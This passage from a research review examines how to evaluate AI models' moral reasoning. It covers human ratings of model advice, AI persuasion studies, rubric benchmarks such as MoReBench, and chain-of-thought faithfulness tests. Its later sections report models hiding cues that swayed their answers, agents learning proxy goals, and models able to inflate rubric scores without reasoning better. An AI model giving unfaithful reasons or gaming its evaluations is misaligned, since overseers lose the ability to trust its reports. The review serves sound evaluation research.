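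In the 2024 preprint, raters preferred the models' justifications in scenarios where the person deciding would have to cause harm directly. The published version, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), reports no overall preference for human responses and a preference for the models' justifications only in especially difficult moral scenarios. Raters also agreed less often with responses they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. This may be prejudice against AI, but raters may also have guessed "AI" when they disliked an answer.

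Asking about the verdict and the reasons separately could reveal people who accept one but reject the other. However, the preprint's agreement score averages the two replies, so it can't distinguish people who accept only the verdict from people who accept only the reasons.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a stronger human comparison, an expert ethicist. People rated a language model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's. The raters had no answer key, so even their ratings of correctness were opinions. The model may have scored higher because its advice was right, or because it was clearer or more tactful.

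### Changing people's verdicts

People might rate reasons highly without changing their own verdicts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would have good results. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

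Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several others might care a lot about rules or only a little about results. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act has large benefits, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other half, the benefits are too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject the act. If R₁ is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefits are small, and R₂ is the share they reject when the benefits are large, then

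U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

U measures how much the person responds to results, and D measures how often they reject harm when results don't determine their answer. Someone who rejects 90% of harmful acts with small benefits and 60% of those with large benefits has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

The table gives the average score, on a standardised scale, for the outlook each chatbot argued for. The standard deviation across people was about 0.8 at the start, so each chatbot moved its group by roughly one standard deviation.

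| Chatbot | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (D score) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian (U score) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Neither chatbot significantly changed the score for the other outlook. After two weeks, 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that utilitarian shifts last better, because only the deontological score fell significantly. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

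People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, then asked everyone about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The chatbots again shifted people towards their own outlooks, by about 0.6 compared with the control group. People with higher deontological scores were less likely to support the policies, which included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that by raising these scores, the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. This assumes that higher scores cause the opposition. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, possibly because people who care about results can disagree about what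 a policy's results would be.

A single argument can also reverse a verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people in Japan judged two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge. At first, 65% approved of pulling the switch and 27% approved of pushing the man. GPT-4o had written arguments against both answers to each dilemma. Participants read aloud the one against their own answer and judged again.

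In the switch dilemma, 32.31% of participants reversed their verdict, and in the footbridge dilemma 36.92% did. A reversal meant crossing the middle of a six-point scale, so moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted. In the switch dilemma, 39% of participants aged 65 or over reversed, compared with 23% of those under 30, but the age difference across both dilemmas could be due to chance. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse. So were people who had felt less confident, though only in the switch dilemma. Trust in AI and experience with language models made no significant difference.

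These percentages are hard to attribute to GPT-4o's arguments. No group judged a second time without reading an argument, so some participants may have changed their answers anyway. An experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them an argument against it, and some may have switched to be agreeable.

In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff compared advice from an AI with advice from a human, which Tamura and colleagues didn't do. People were much less likely to keep their first moral decision when the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had similar effects. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decisions.

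### Following reasons or following a recommendation

Someone who changes their verdict after reading a model's argument may have weighed the reasons, or may have adopted the conclusion because the model recommended it, which philosophers call deference. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two in three experiments with people in the United Kingdom.

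The dilemmas were everyday ones rather than trolley problems. In one, someone promises to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could sell it online for $300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option. The "altruistic" advice was to keep the promise, and the "egoistic" advice was to take the higher price. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale between the two options.

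In the first experiment, 189 people read advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice. The label did not significantly affect their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether people defer to advisers who have earned their trust. Its 490 participants first asked a chatbot for advice about other problems. The chatbot gave half of them sensible answers and the rest useless ones, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless chatbot −33 and the sensible one 38. But when both chatbots then gave the same advice about a dilemma such as the laptop, the advice changed people's answers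 about equally. The students in Jones and colleagues' study likewise ignored an adviser's bad record unless somebody told them the correct answers.

This result makes sense if people judge each argument on its merits, since a bad adviser can still offer a good reason. The third experiment tested that explanation by changing the reasons. All 663 participants read a recommendation to choose the egoistic option. One group also read GPT-4o's good reasons for it, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma with no reasons, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

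The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards the egoistic option, and the published averages imply that the one with good reasons moved them about 10. The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment might have missed a real difference that small. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma also failed to make it more persuasive.

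The good reasons in the laptop dilemma may have had little effect because anyone can see that $100 more is useful and that an uncle might understand. Reasons about the merger could matter more, as the Wikipedia evidence did in González and colleagues' experiment, because few people would know without being told that the company can undo the merger.

Absurd reasons backfired, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that people don't accept everything, but a value model trained to win endorsement would be unlikely to produce a reason about sentient laptops. Participants who read good reasons said more often that the advice had made them rethink, though their verdicts moved about as far as those of participants who read none. An experimenter who asks judges whether the reasons convinced them may therefore overestimate how much the reasons mattered.

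### Persuading better than debate champions

A model that is better at persuading people would presumably win more endorsements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people, the first three about politics. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Policy positions differ from trolley dilemmas, but they also combine disputed facts with values and have no answer key.

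The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

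Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write replies as short and as slow as a human's. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. People exchanged as many messages with it as with the unrestricted AI, so the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information in each message.

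This supports Irving and colleagues' proposal to keep statements in a debate short, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters. More information could improve people's judgment, but it also gives them more claims to check. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), reported that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If the same happened with a value model's stated reasons, training for endorsement would increase persuasive errors, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

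The effect extends to actions as well as stated opinions. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

### Learning from an argument or being led by it

People may change their verdict because they noticed a consideration they had missed, or because they deferred to the speaker and would have followed the opposite advice just as readily. Many of these results fit both explanations. Deciding exactly when influence becomes manipulation is as hard as Carlsmith suggests, but experimenters can collect evidence about which explanation is right without knowing the correct verdict.

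Giving one group an argument for the merger and another group an argument against it can provide some of this evidence, if the experimenter measures how far each group moves. As a simplification, suppose that any competent argument moves people m points towards its own side, and that better reasons add t points for the side that has them and take away t points from the other side. Then the two groups move by

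s₁ = m + t and s₂ = m − t

so m is half the sum of the two shifts and t is half their difference. If people are only being led, t is close to zero. If they respond only to the quality of the reasons, most of the movement is towards one side.

Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots moved people by 0.83 and 0.84, and the t for the difference is almost exactly zero. The two figures come from different scales, one for how much people care about rules and one for how much they care about results, and a person can come to care more about both. The similar shifts look like people being led, but each chatbot may have taught people to notice something they had been neglecting.

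Shifts in opposite directions on a single scale are hard to compare when people start closer to one end. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, egoistic advice from the sensible chatbot moved people about 18 points and altruistic advice about 6, so t is 6 in favour of the egoistic option. But people had started well towards the altruistic end, so they had more room to move away from it.

The same thing can happen when one answer is plainly right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Taken at face value, t favours the worse fund, perhaps because many people would have chosen correctly without advice, so a chatbot could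 only make their choices worse. Here m, about 25 points, is more informative because it measures how far people move in either direction, even when one direction is plainly a mistake.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, nobody talked to both chatbots. A better test would let everyone hear both sides. Half the participants could talk to a model that defends the merger and then to one that opposes it, and the other half could talk to them in the opposite order. If participants' final verdicts depend on which model they talked to last, they are being led. If both groups reach similar verdicts, those verdicts come closer to the ones people would give after considering rival arguments, as reflective equilibrium requires. Agreement between the groups would still not prove the verdict right, because both models might fail to mention the customer's child, or both groups might share a prejudice.

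How long a change lasts is less informative. Lyu and colleagues take the effect after two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. An effect that lasts that long makes it unlikely that people were only being polite to a chatbot, but people can also internalise bad arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and others in which it persuaded people to adopt them. A change that fades within days would be more informative, because it would suggest that people had not understood or remembered the reasons.

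Changing the reasons is a more direct test. Suppose a judge accepts the merger partly because the company can undo it. If the experimenter then describes a company that can't, a judge who had weighed that reason should become less willing to accept the merger, while a judge who had only followed the recommendation would probably give the same verdict. Landes and colleagues' third experiment similarly took the reasons away, and about 7 of the 10 points of movement remained, so most of the change in everyday dilemmas looks like deference. Landes and colleagues think people may be especially likely to defer in bioethical dilemmas, where the details are complicated and the outcomes uncertain, as they are in the merger.

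## Benchmarks that grade moral reasoning instead of verdicts

Experiments that measure how much a model's reasons persuade people can't show whether the reasons are good. Some researchers therefore ask experts to list what good reasoning about a case should contain, then check a model's reasoning against that list, called a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer's score is the share of the total weight that it earns.

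### What verdicts leave untested

*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov, Hendy, Snoswell, Lazar and colleagues, criticises most tests of a model's moral competence for checking only whether it predicts people's verdicts. It also objects that the usual test scenarios point out the morally relevant features for the model, and that few tests check whether a model notices when it needs more information. It proposes scoring five abilities separately: finding the relevant features, weighing how much each one matters, giving reasons for those weights, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising missing information.

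This matters for novel options because a model can memorize familiar verdicts. Its training text contains many discussions of trolley problems and broken promises, so it may judge a broken promise correctly without any moral reasoning. It has no usual verdict to repeat about merging two people's memories. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argued this point in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, they contend that evidence of genuine moral understanding in language models is still lacking.

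### How a rubric produces a score

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics totaling 23,018 criteria. In some dilemmas a person asks an AI for advice, and in others the AI itself has to act. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote the rubrics. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and a second revised them. Each criterion had to concern a single feature of the answer that a checker could mark yes or no. It also had to be one that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument.

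The experts gave each criterion a weight from +1 for a useful detail to +3 for something without which the answer is fundamentally flawed. Negative weights, down to −3, mark faults. Fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight. An answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative criterion's weight by avoiding the fault, so if every weight counts as a positive number,

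score = 100 × (weight of merits present + weight of faults avoided) / (total weight)

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition sees that Alex, the most reliable climber, is slightly confused, a possible sign of early altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it loses this season's only chance to collect data that might help patients. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's close friend, believes the team can go on safely. The rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 51.

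Two invented answers both argue that the research matters but Alex may be in serious danger, so in this case the leader should turn back. The longer one also repeats some facts from the scenario, namely that turning back could cost the team its grant, damage reputations and delay medical research, and that Alex is the most reliable climber.

| Part of the rubric | Weight available | Short answer | Long answer |
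|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the dilemma and the competing values | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Costs of turning back | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Alex's role and the dangers of going on | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Maya's view | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| States a conclusion and justifies it | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Avoids two faults | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 29 |

The short answer scores 39 and the long one 57, although the long one gives no better reason for turning back. An empty answer would score 12 because it avoids both faults. An answer that recommended going on could score 100, because the criteria for the conclusion only require the answer to state one, justify it and keep it consistent with the values it mentions. An answer would get no points for considering what Alex wants, or whether a confused climber can still consent to the risk, because none of the 20 criteria covers either question.

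### Testing the rubrics

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks each answer by deciding yes or no for each criterion. Before relying on it, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently mark 300 answers by models. GPT-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (77 versus 75, on a scale where perfect agreement is 100 and guessing gives about 50). But the experts often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

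The next test was whether the rubrics could separate good reasoning from bad. Six experts wrote poor, middling and good answers of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. The instructions compared these levels to the reasoning of a middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. The scores differed significantly between the levels. This was a fairly easy test, since the instructions for poor answers included ignoring important considerations and overlooking many of the people affected. Rubrics count exactly these omissions. A harder test would compare two equally thorough answers, one with a mistake in its argument.

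Chiu and colleagues also wanted the rubrics to be neutral between conclusions. They assigned the first group of experts a conclusion at random for each of the 30 dilemmas, and asked five other experts to write a good answer for the opposite conclusion. The first group's good answers scored 0.53 on average and the second group's 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, this comparison would probably have found no difference even if the rubrics were biased. If every rubric gave 20 extra points to one of the two conclusions, the two averages would still be close, because the first group's conclusions were random and each group would have defended the favoured conclusion about half the time. A better test would measure the gap between the two answers to each dilemma, regardless of which scored higher, and compare it with the gap between two good answers that reach the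 same conclusion.

### How the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. They mainly scored the models' thinking traces, the text these models write before they answer. The traces scored 55 on average and the final answers 72. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored 36 and its answers 74. For models like Gemini, whose developers don't release the full traces, the researchers had to score summaries, so low trace scores may partly reflect what the summaries left out.

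In their traces, models satisfied 81% of criteria on avoiding harmful advice, their best category, and 48% of those on explaining how considerations combine to support a conclusion, their worst. The comparison overstates their caution, because avoiding a fault can take no effort. For example, a blank response would meet both criteria on harmful advice in the climbing rubric.

The benchmark also includes 150 dilemmas in which the model must reason according to one of five ethical theories. Models scored about 65 on utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, but 58 on virtue ethics and 57 on a theory that derives morality from bargaining between self-interested people. A value model may therefore give fuller reasons from some moral outlooks than others.

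In the five families that included models of several sizes, the largest model never had the highest trace score, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. They therefore also report a score corrected for length:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / (average length in characters)

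Correcting for length changes the ranking. GPT-5's score falls from 61 to 16 because its traces average 3,895 characters, while Claude Opus 4.1 leads with 40 because its traces average 1,272. The correction seems too strong. A model that always wrote 100 characters and earned only the 12 points for avoiding faults in the climbing dilemma would get a corrected score of 118. Neither ranking is trustworthy, because the uncorrected score favours long answers and the corrected score favours short ones.

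The scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, or with users' preferences between chatbots. Chiu and colleagues conclude that progress in these areas doesn't predict progress in moral reasoning.

### Asking models to write the rubric

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar replied that such scores underestimate the models. People answering a moral question don't usually list every relevant consideration, so leaving one out doesn't show that they would have failed to think of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave each model the same task as the experts, which was to read a dilemma and write a rubric for it, following a version of the experts' instructions. The judge model then checked whether the model's rubric made the same point as each of the experts' criteria.

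On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by three leading models covered 84–89% of the weight in the experts' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68–72. Rubrics written by four small models covered 81–86%, while their ordinary answers had scored 53–58.

The small models' success may mean that most language models know which considerations matter, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or that the check was lenient. A list of 20 general criteria touches on much of what anyone could say about a dilemma. Checking the experts' criteria against a rubric that the model wrote for a different dilemma would show how much of the coverage comes from points that fit almost any case. Zhu and Lazar also used software that measures similarity of meaning to compare the criteria across all 500 dilemmas. The software found a close match in the models' rubrics for only 53.5% of the experts' points, though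 it can miss the same idea in different words.

Zhu and Lazar also found more than twice as many points made only by the models as points made only by the experts, even though they had selected the 100 dilemmas to favour the experts. But about 45% of the models' extra points concerned how to frame or carry out the reasoning, such as connecting it to the conclusion. Only 15% concerned consequences, compared with 36% of the experts' extra points.

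In one dilemma, a music journalist could write a piece celebrating a band whose singer faces credible allegations. Only the experts noted that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless, while only GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might bias them.

Zhu and Lazar then looked for faults in the experts' criteria that would explain the low scores for ordinary answers. Many criteria broke the rule that most good answers should meet every criterion. For example, one required the answer to explain that a user who refuses medication leaves their therapist unsure how to proceed. GPT-5.4 rewrote it so that an answer only had to address what refusing would mean for the user's treatment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the change. This process changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9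 to 89.3, and every model gained 17 to 21 points.

More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise. On the criteria that changed, five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored 52–59 before the rewriting and 94–97 after it. Criteria that almost every answer meets reveal little about reasoning. With the new rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Marking the experts' poor, middling and good answers again would show whether the rewritten rubrics still give better answers higher scores.

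The low scores in *MoReBench* are therefore poor evidence that models reason badly about morality. If the experts' own good answers, which scored 0.53 and 0.55, were graded on the same scale as the models, they earned only about half of the available weight, less than the average model's final answer. The finding that larger models have little advantage still holds, and the differences between models are even smaller under the rewritten rubrics. It is still unclear whether models are worst at combining considerations because, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, rubrics of this kind can't test whether an argument contains fallacies or fits its conclusion.

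### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Almost every fact in the climbing dilemma matters morally, so a model can do well by commenting on each one. Real cases include many irrelevant facts. Kilov and colleagues tested this in two experiments that compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. On the usual kind of scenario, the models generally did better than the non-experts. On new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

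Lazar co-wrote both this paper and the optimistic reply to *MoReBench*. The results are compatible, since a model may know what matters in general and still overlook it in a particular case. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write a good rubric and still fail in messier settings. They also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

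For the merger, the model might have to read a long file on each customer. If it missed the one line about a young child among pages of medical results and payment details, it couldn't apply the principle that parents have duties to their children.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A rubric measures a model's reasons against what experts think they should include. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models' reasons with the ones people actually give. It uses 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions. Three people and seven models judged each item under the same instructions. For three of the five kinds of item, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

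The three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as the majority of people on 88–89% of items. To compare reasons, the researchers used the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of choices that two lists share by the number of different choices that appear on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a person says an act is wrong because it causes harm and breaks a promise, and a model says it is wrong because it causes harm and is disrespectful. They share one of the three principles between them, so J is about 0.33. J is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

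The table shows average overlap for the principles and how often two judges gave the same reason when they could choose only one. The last column also includes smaller open models.

| What they chose | Two people | Two commercial models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an act wrong (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles that apply to an excuse (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
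| Main reason about an excuse (same choice) | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Main reason about what someone deserves (same choice) | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The models' principles overlapped with a person's by 0.35. Two people who judged the same acts overlapped by only 0.42, because an act can be wrong in several ways at once and people mention different ones. The models' reasons therefore differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's would. Without the figure for people, an evaluator might blame the models for disagreement that is normal among humans.

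The commercial models resembled each other much more than people did, so if three of them give the same reason for a verdict, that is weaker support than three people giving it independently.

Models also consistently differed from people in their reasons for rejecting excuses. People most often said that a bad excuse was irrelevant to the duty (38% of their choices), while models most often said that something was morally wrong (56–57%). In one item, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. Every person and model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called the theft irrelevant to the toll, but all the models chose "morally wrong".

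The difference could matter if the driver had instead borrowed the car from a sister. Someone who thinks the car's origin is irrelevant would still reject the excuse, but a model that rejected the first excuse because of the theft would need a new reason to reject this one, and might accept it. Machidon and colleagues stress that their categories record only the reasons models state, so testing the model on the second case would also help show whether its stated reason was the real one.

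The human figures come from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and Machidon and colleagues chose the items themselves. People elsewhere might choose different principles, and the gap between people and models might be larger or smaller.

### Rubrics for options no one has judged

A checker using a rubric answers narrow questions about content, so a confident style should count for less than it would with a judge asked whether an argument is convincing. Experts could write a rubric for the merger without agreeing on a verdict. It would probably cover consent, whether the procedure can be undone, and whether a person survives wherever their memories do.

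But a rubric can only reward considerations its writers thought of. In the climbing dilemma, the scenario supplied the facts, and people have long experience of choosing between a goal and a companion's safety. Even so, the rubric left out Alex's consent. Nobody has experience with merged people, so experts writing a rubric about them would probably overlook more.

The rule that criteria must be general makes this worse. It excludes points that only a few good answers would make, and Zhu and Lazar's rewriting applied it more strictly. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to avoid penalising good answers that take an unusual route. But for a novel option, the decisive consideration may be one that most good answers miss. The experts could give credit for any important point that isn't on the list, but the checker would then have to decide what counts as important, and a rubric is supposed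 to avoid that kind of open-ended judgment.

Criteria about method might transfer better than criteria about content. Chiu and colleagues told their experts that good reasoning states the assumptions it relies on and identifies facts that would change the conclusion. An answer about the merger could do both by admitting that "nobody dies" assumes memories are enough for survival. But an answer could also meet them by stating a trivial assumption, and a checker who marks only yes or no might not notice.

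Rubrics like the one for the climbing dilemma mostly catch omissions and rarely catch false premises or wrong weighting. An answer that falsely claimed the company had already undone many mergers would still meet a criterion that requires it to discuss reversibility. An answer could also meet a criterion that requires it to mention the child while giving the child almost no weight.

These gaps matter more if developers train a model to score well. Chiu and colleagues cite work by Gunjal and colleagues (2025) that uses rubric scores as training rewards in fields where outcomes are hard to verify. A model trained on rubrics like the one for the climbing dilemma could raise its score by mentioning everything an expert might have listed, and it would seldom lose points for irrelevant remarks because there are so few negative criteria. Its score could then rise without better reasoning, as approval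 rose without better answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Developers could check for this without knowing whether the merger is permissible. They could train the model on one group's rubrics and have a second group of experts, who haven't seen them, write new rubrics for the same dilemmas. If the model's scores rose much more on the first set than on the second, it would have learned the first group's lists instead of becoming better at finding what matters. The test would miss any consideration that both groups overlooked.

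## Tests of whether stated reasons drive a model's verdicts

An argument can meet every criterion on a rubric even if it played no part in the model's verdict. That matters little to someone deciding only about the merger, but whatever produced this verdict will also produce the model's verdict on the next option.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a reinforcement learning agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and nobody could see the mistake while the coin stayed there. A value model that had learned to approve of the words "voluntary service" would be just as hard to catch as long as every service described that way really was voluntary.

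Faithful reasons, which reflect what produced the verdict, would expose such a mistake. Researchers test for faithfulness by changing something and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. This doesn't require knowing the correct verdict, so they could run the tests on the merger.

Whether the model writes its reasons before or after its verdict also matters. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so written reasons can cause the verdict only if they come first. Whatever led to the verdict may also have led to reasons written after it. Many recent models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer, and most of the research examines this text.

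### Planting a cue

In one test, the experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer but should make no difference. If the model switches to that answer, the experimenter checks whether its stated reasons mention the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and a remark that the user suspected a certain answer was right. On 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

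In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Their hints included a remark that a professor favoured one answer and a file that contained the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that would be improper to use, such as an answer obtained without permission, the figures were 20% and 29%. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than chains that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

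Both models are old by 2026 standards, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) again reports that models systematically underreport what influences their answers. Researchers disagree about what this proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It might describe steps that led to the answer but omit that the hint settled a close choice between two of them, which would be a lesser fault than stating something false.

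Someone who wants to predict the next verdict, though, may most need to know about the omitted influence. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of chains of thought, describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability because a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

A developer could plant a cue in the merger case by describing 200 unfamiliar procedures twice, with the same facts about consent each time, and calling them "a voluntary service" only in the second version. Suppose the verdict changes from "not permissible" to "permissible" in 60 cases, and the reasons mention the phrase in only three of them. A judge reading the other 57 sets of reasons could not see the phrase's influence. Some of the 60 verdicts would have changed anyway because a model's answers vary, so the developer would also have to ask the same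 question repeatedly without the cue.

### Changing the reasoning

A planted cue can show that a model's stated reasons omit something that influenced its verdict. To test whether the stated reasons themselves have any effect, an experimenter can alter them and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut the chain of thought short and asked for an answer at once, or inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. They also paraphrased the chain to check whether its exact wording carried information beyond its meaning. The answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks, while in others the models mostly ignored it. Larger models relied on it less on most tasks.

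In the merger case, the experimenter could change the stated reason "the company can undo the merger within a year" to "the company can never undo the merger". If the output is still "permissible", reversibility may have played no part in the verdict. It may also have counted in the merger's favor, but consent and survival were sufficient without it. Or the model may have disregarded the altered sentence because it contradicts the description of the case. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would have to change the reasons in combination and change the description to match.

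*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) ran the test in both directions on fact-checking, using the language model LLaDA. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA starts from blanks and fills them in over several passes, so researchers can fix any part of the text and have the model write the rest. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict, 44% of the justifications contradicted it and supported the correct one. When they altered the justification instead, the verdict depended strongly on the justification's quality. LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few passes, then wrote a justification, and later passes relied on that justification. A justification can therefore begin as a rationalisation and still affect the final verdict.

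The best evidence that moral reasoning affects choices comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (2026). Two open models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, faced scenarios in which one choice violated a moral norm. In some conditions they first reasoned about what was at stake, and in others they first did a filler task unrelated to morality. Reasoning moved the choice towards the model's own moral judgment. The probability of the violating choice after reasoning was about 30% of its level after the filler task for Llama-3.1, and about 72% for OLMo-3. The reductions were nearly the same without the pressure to violate the norm.

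On OLMo-3, about a third of the effect came from naming the norm, and the rest came with the reasoning. But only 8% of OLMo-3's reasoning finished within the 512-token limit, so that result mostly concerns unfinished reasoning. A general effect of thinking first also doesn't show which of the stated considerations affected the verdict. A model's verdict might depend on the mention of harm and not on anything its argument then adds about consent.

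*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only somewhat more stable. Its researchers searched three models' chains of thought, on a sample of 1,200 scenarios, for signs of real checking, such as comparing the conclusion with the stated facts or reconsidering a first leaning. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because a model can write "let me reconsider" and then repeat its first opinion.

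### Predicting the answer to a changed case

The last kind of test starts from the use people have for an explanation, which is to know what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out in two phases. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees a case, the target model's answer and a changed version of the case, and predicts the answer to the changed version. The observer then makes the same prediction with the model's explanation as well. The explanation is useful to the extent that it improves the predictions:

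gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

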